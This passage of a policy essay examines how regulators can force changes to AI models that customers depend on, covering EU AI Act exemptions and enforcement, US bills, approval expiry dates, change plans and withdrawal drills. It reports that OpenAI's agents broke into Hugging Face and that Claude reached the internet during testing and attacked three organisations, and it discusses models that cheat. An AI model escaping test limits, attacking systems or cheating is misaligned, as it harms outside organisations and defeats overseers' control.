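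Exemptions did prolong the life of old plants, but there is weaker evidence that they made the air dirtier than having no rule at all. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 electricity companies and found that stricter rules for new plants had slowed the replacement of old ones. They did not find a clear increase in total emissions. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that owners of exempt plants invested less when the government enforced New Source Review more strictly, but emissions did not measurably change.

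Stavins favoured policies that treat old and new sources alike, such as tradable permits, which let each owner either clean up or pay someone else to do so. Congress used such permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, and they covered existing plants. It's hard to see how to trade permits for deception or cheating by AI models, because a lapse in a hospital's system is not interchangeable with a lapse in a shop's.

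### Whether rapid turnover solves the problem

A power plant can run for 50 years, but few AI models stay in service for more than two. Faster improvement also changes the calculation above. If the new system were worth 130 instead of 110, it would still be worth 115 after compliance, and the company would replace its exempt system without pressure from a regulator.

For general-purpose models, this probably makes the EU's exemption fairly harmless. Claude 3 and ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o are no longer available, so the August 2027 deadline will never apply to those hosted services. A provider could still update an old model repeatedly without losing its extra time, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything it develops from the same large initial training run as one model. But the extra time runs out in August 2027, which removes most of the advantage of keeping an old model.

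The exemption for private high-risk systems has no such end date, and the products it covers may last much longer than the models inside them. A maker that relies on a hosted model will have to change models when the provider retires the old one. If regulators treat that as a significant change, the product will lose its exemption within a year or two. Otherwise, it could stay exempt through many replacements.

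A maker that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep its product exempt by changing nothing. The exemption might even encourage this, since regular repairs risk bringing a product under the rules. Turnover is therefore a good reason to worry less about exempt models, but not about exempt products.

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model without proof that the model has caused damage. However, it can require measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern", according to the AI Act Service Desk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

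This procedure suits an entrenched model quite well, because the provider knows which changes would disrupt its customers least and a binding commitment can include a timetable. But the provider could prolong the dialogue while more customers build on the model. A deadline for the talks would limit that risk.

A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 products, retesting and repairs cost $100 million even when 30% of the products failed. A fine could therefore be much larger than the cost of the disruption the request would cause, and imposing it would not interrupt anyone's service.

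The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so it can supervise a company's model and chatbot together. Most other businesses that use AI remain under national authorities. If the Commission ordered a disruptive change, hospitals and employers would probably complain mostly to their own governments, even though those governments had not issued the order.

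The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiries after that summer's security incidents as their first test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU.

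The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. No one has ordered either company to change a model, so the episode does not yet show whether regulators can require changes in practice.

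But it has already exposed a possible gap in legal power. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. If the Act does not cover them, the Commission's authority begins at about the point where customers start to depend on a model, when changes become harder to require.

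### American proposals for before and after release

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ most in what a developer must do before release.

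Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

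Testing a model before internal use matters because its developer can come to depend on it before release. If the company's engineers write most of their code with the model, a regulator that restricts it would disrupt their work, even though no customer has used it.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Kim cites 6 to 12 months as a typical model lifetime, so that delay would span one and a half to three generations of models. Until then, the government's main new power would be an emergency stop, the order it would find hardest to use against a model that hospitals and banks relied on.

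The same weakness affects a narrower bipartisan bill from July 2026, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The government could also restrict a risky model instead of shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That option may be more useful, because in the railway case a penalty that threatened to stop the trains made the government's deadline less credible.

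The definition of danger in these bills will also determine which faults a regulator can address. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that cheated in small ways 10,000 times a day might never meet that test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, describes it as mainly a visibility bill that relies on transparency, audits and incident reports, with an added emergency power.

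The Trump administration already reviews some models before release. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as putting much the same approach into law.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt more directly with the disruption that a shutdown might cause. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled and, in doing so, to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it left developers to weigh the disruption and did not require anyone to reduce it in advance. Newsom accepted that AI posed real risks, but his main objection was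 that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in dangerous settings.

### Approval and expiry dates

Approval before release is attractive mainly because withholding it from a new model deprives the provider of future sales without forcing any hospital to stop work. The FAA got Boeing to redesign the engine anti-ice system on the MAX 7 before certifying it, even though airlines had been waiting for the aircraft for years. Approval gives regulators much less power if people can use the product during the review, as the US government found with Microsoft's GCC High.

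Approval takes time, however, and AI models do not last long. A three-month review would equal a quarter of the life of a model that lasted a year, or half the life of one that lasted six months. Large companies can absorb such delays better than small ones. Reviewers will also miss faults that appear only in wide use, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Once a government has approved a model, it may be slower to admit that approving it was a mistake.

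An expiry date on an approval lets the regulator review a product again without starting a case against it while it is in use, because the provider must apply for renewal. A two-year approval would place little burden on the providers of most AI models, because they would retire the models before it expired. It would mainly affect the few models that lasted longer, which are probably also the ones with the most built around them.

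Medical devices show how an expiry date can fail. The EU adopted stricter rules for them in 2017, and certificates issued under the old rules were due to lapse by May 2024. Too few assessment bodies were ready to handle the applications, and hospitals faced shortages. In March 2023, the EU extended many of the certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The old certificates would have lapsed without any further action, but regulators could not let thousands of devices disappear at once. Spreading the expiry dates over several years and having more assessors would have helped.

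Expiry dates also weaken a fair complaint by users. A clinic that buys a lawful product, trains its staff and signs a five-year contract has reason to object if the government changes the rules a year later, because it relied on the existing law and may have had no part in creating the fault in the product. If the clinic knows the expiry date in advance, it can plan for it, for instance by signing a shorter contract. But some clinics will be reluctant to invest in a product they might lose.

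When the government must act without warning, it can compensate users, as it did with rural telephone carriers. Compensation is easier to justify for a clinic that could not have known about a fault than for a company that rushed out a product just before a deadline.

### Change plans agreed in advance

If every significant change to a product requires a new approval, a company may leave a known fault unfixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to avoid this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In a plan, the maker of an AI medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

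The FDA used the idea before the law, notably in 2020 for Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned for in its first assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

For a widely used language model, a plan might commit the provider to run a set of tests for cheating, repair the model if cheating exceeds a set limit, and give customers a minimum period of notice. It could also require the provider to keep the previous version available while customers retest, unless the fault is too dangerous. Customers would then know what kinds of change to expect and could design their products accordingly. Kim's finding that longer notice greatly reduces late moves suggests that this would help.

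These plans work best for changes that the maker wants to make. The FDA's plans allow a company to improve its device, whereas a regulator enforcing an alignment requirement may need a change that the provider would rather avoid. A plan also cannot describe the repair for a fault that nobody has discovered. A loosely written plan could let a provider weaken its safeguards without a new review, so the regulator would have to check what the provider did under it.

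### Exit plans and second suppliers

Financial regulators expect firms that depend on a technology supplier to plan for leaving it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions, to test these plans adequately and to review them regularly. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects similar plans, including for a "stressed exit", in which a supplier fails suddenly and there is no time for an orderly move.

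An exit plan prepares a bank in advance so that it can switch suppliers more easily. The bank identifies which of its systems use the model, keeps its data in a form that another supplier can read, and negotiates help with a transition. This also makes a regulator's order more credible, because the order would cause less disruption. As a last resort, EU supervisors can make a financial firm suspend its use of a critical supplier, but that threat would have little force if the firm had no alternative.

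A written plan can be badly wrong, as TSB's was. Exit plans also tend to cover one firm at a time. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of the work in a market and its rivals handle 40%. If a regulator withdraws the largest supplier's model, the rivals will need two and a half times their previous capacity. Each bank may have a good plan to move to the same rival, but that rival cannot take them all, and only a regulator that sees all the plans together would notice.

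Using several suppliers from the start is a stronger precaution, and the Pentagon adopted it after its dispute with Anthropic. But a second supplier is a reliable backup only if the company tests that supplier's model on the same work and retests it whenever either model changes. A tested backup may be worth the money for a bank's fraud checks, but a small shop could reasonably decide to do without its chatbot for a week.

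If all the models share a fault, such as cheating, the useful backup is a way to do the work without a language model. Maintaining this backup is expensive, particularly for organisations that adopted AI so that they would need fewer staff.

### Rehearsing a withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, propose that AI developers prepare to restrict or withdraw a model after release, much as companies prepare for cyberattacks. The measures range from limiting particular users or features to shutting the model down completely. Developers would decide in advance who could order each measure, watch for signs that one was needed, and warn customers that access might change. The proposal depends on the developer keeping control of the model, so it does little about copies of open-weight models.

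Such preparation might have limited the June 2026 shutdown, when Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not single out foreign nationals. A provider already able to separate users by country, or to turn off only the model's hacking abilities, could have offered the government a narrower restriction.

Companies can rehearse a removal as well as plan for it. Software companies sometimes switch off an old feature for a few hours on announced dates before removing it permanently. GitHub did this in 2021 before it stopped accepting passwords for certain operations on stored code. Users who had ignored the emails discovered that something they ran still needed a password, and had time to fix it. An AI provider could do the same before retiring or repairing a model. This might alert many of the developers who, by Kim's estimate, now act only after the old model is gone. It would be less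 likely to expose problems in products that fail silently, unless their makers were watching for failures.

A rehearsal would also let regulators check the forecasts of disruption they get from companies such as Boeing and the railways. If a hospital ran without its AI model for an afternoon, the regulator could see which tasks stopped, which slowed and which were unaffected.

A drill in which firms stop using an AI model for a few hours can itself do harm, so a hospital would sensibly start with billing letters rather than patients' discharge summaries. Some firms would postpone the work until an announced drill ended, much as investors seem to have waited out ChatGPT's outages in 2023. The drill would then seem to cause little disruption, and the regulator could badly underestimate the effects of withdrawing the model permanently. Longer drills would give a better estimate, but they would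 also disrupt more work and meet more of the resistance that the regulator was trying to measure.
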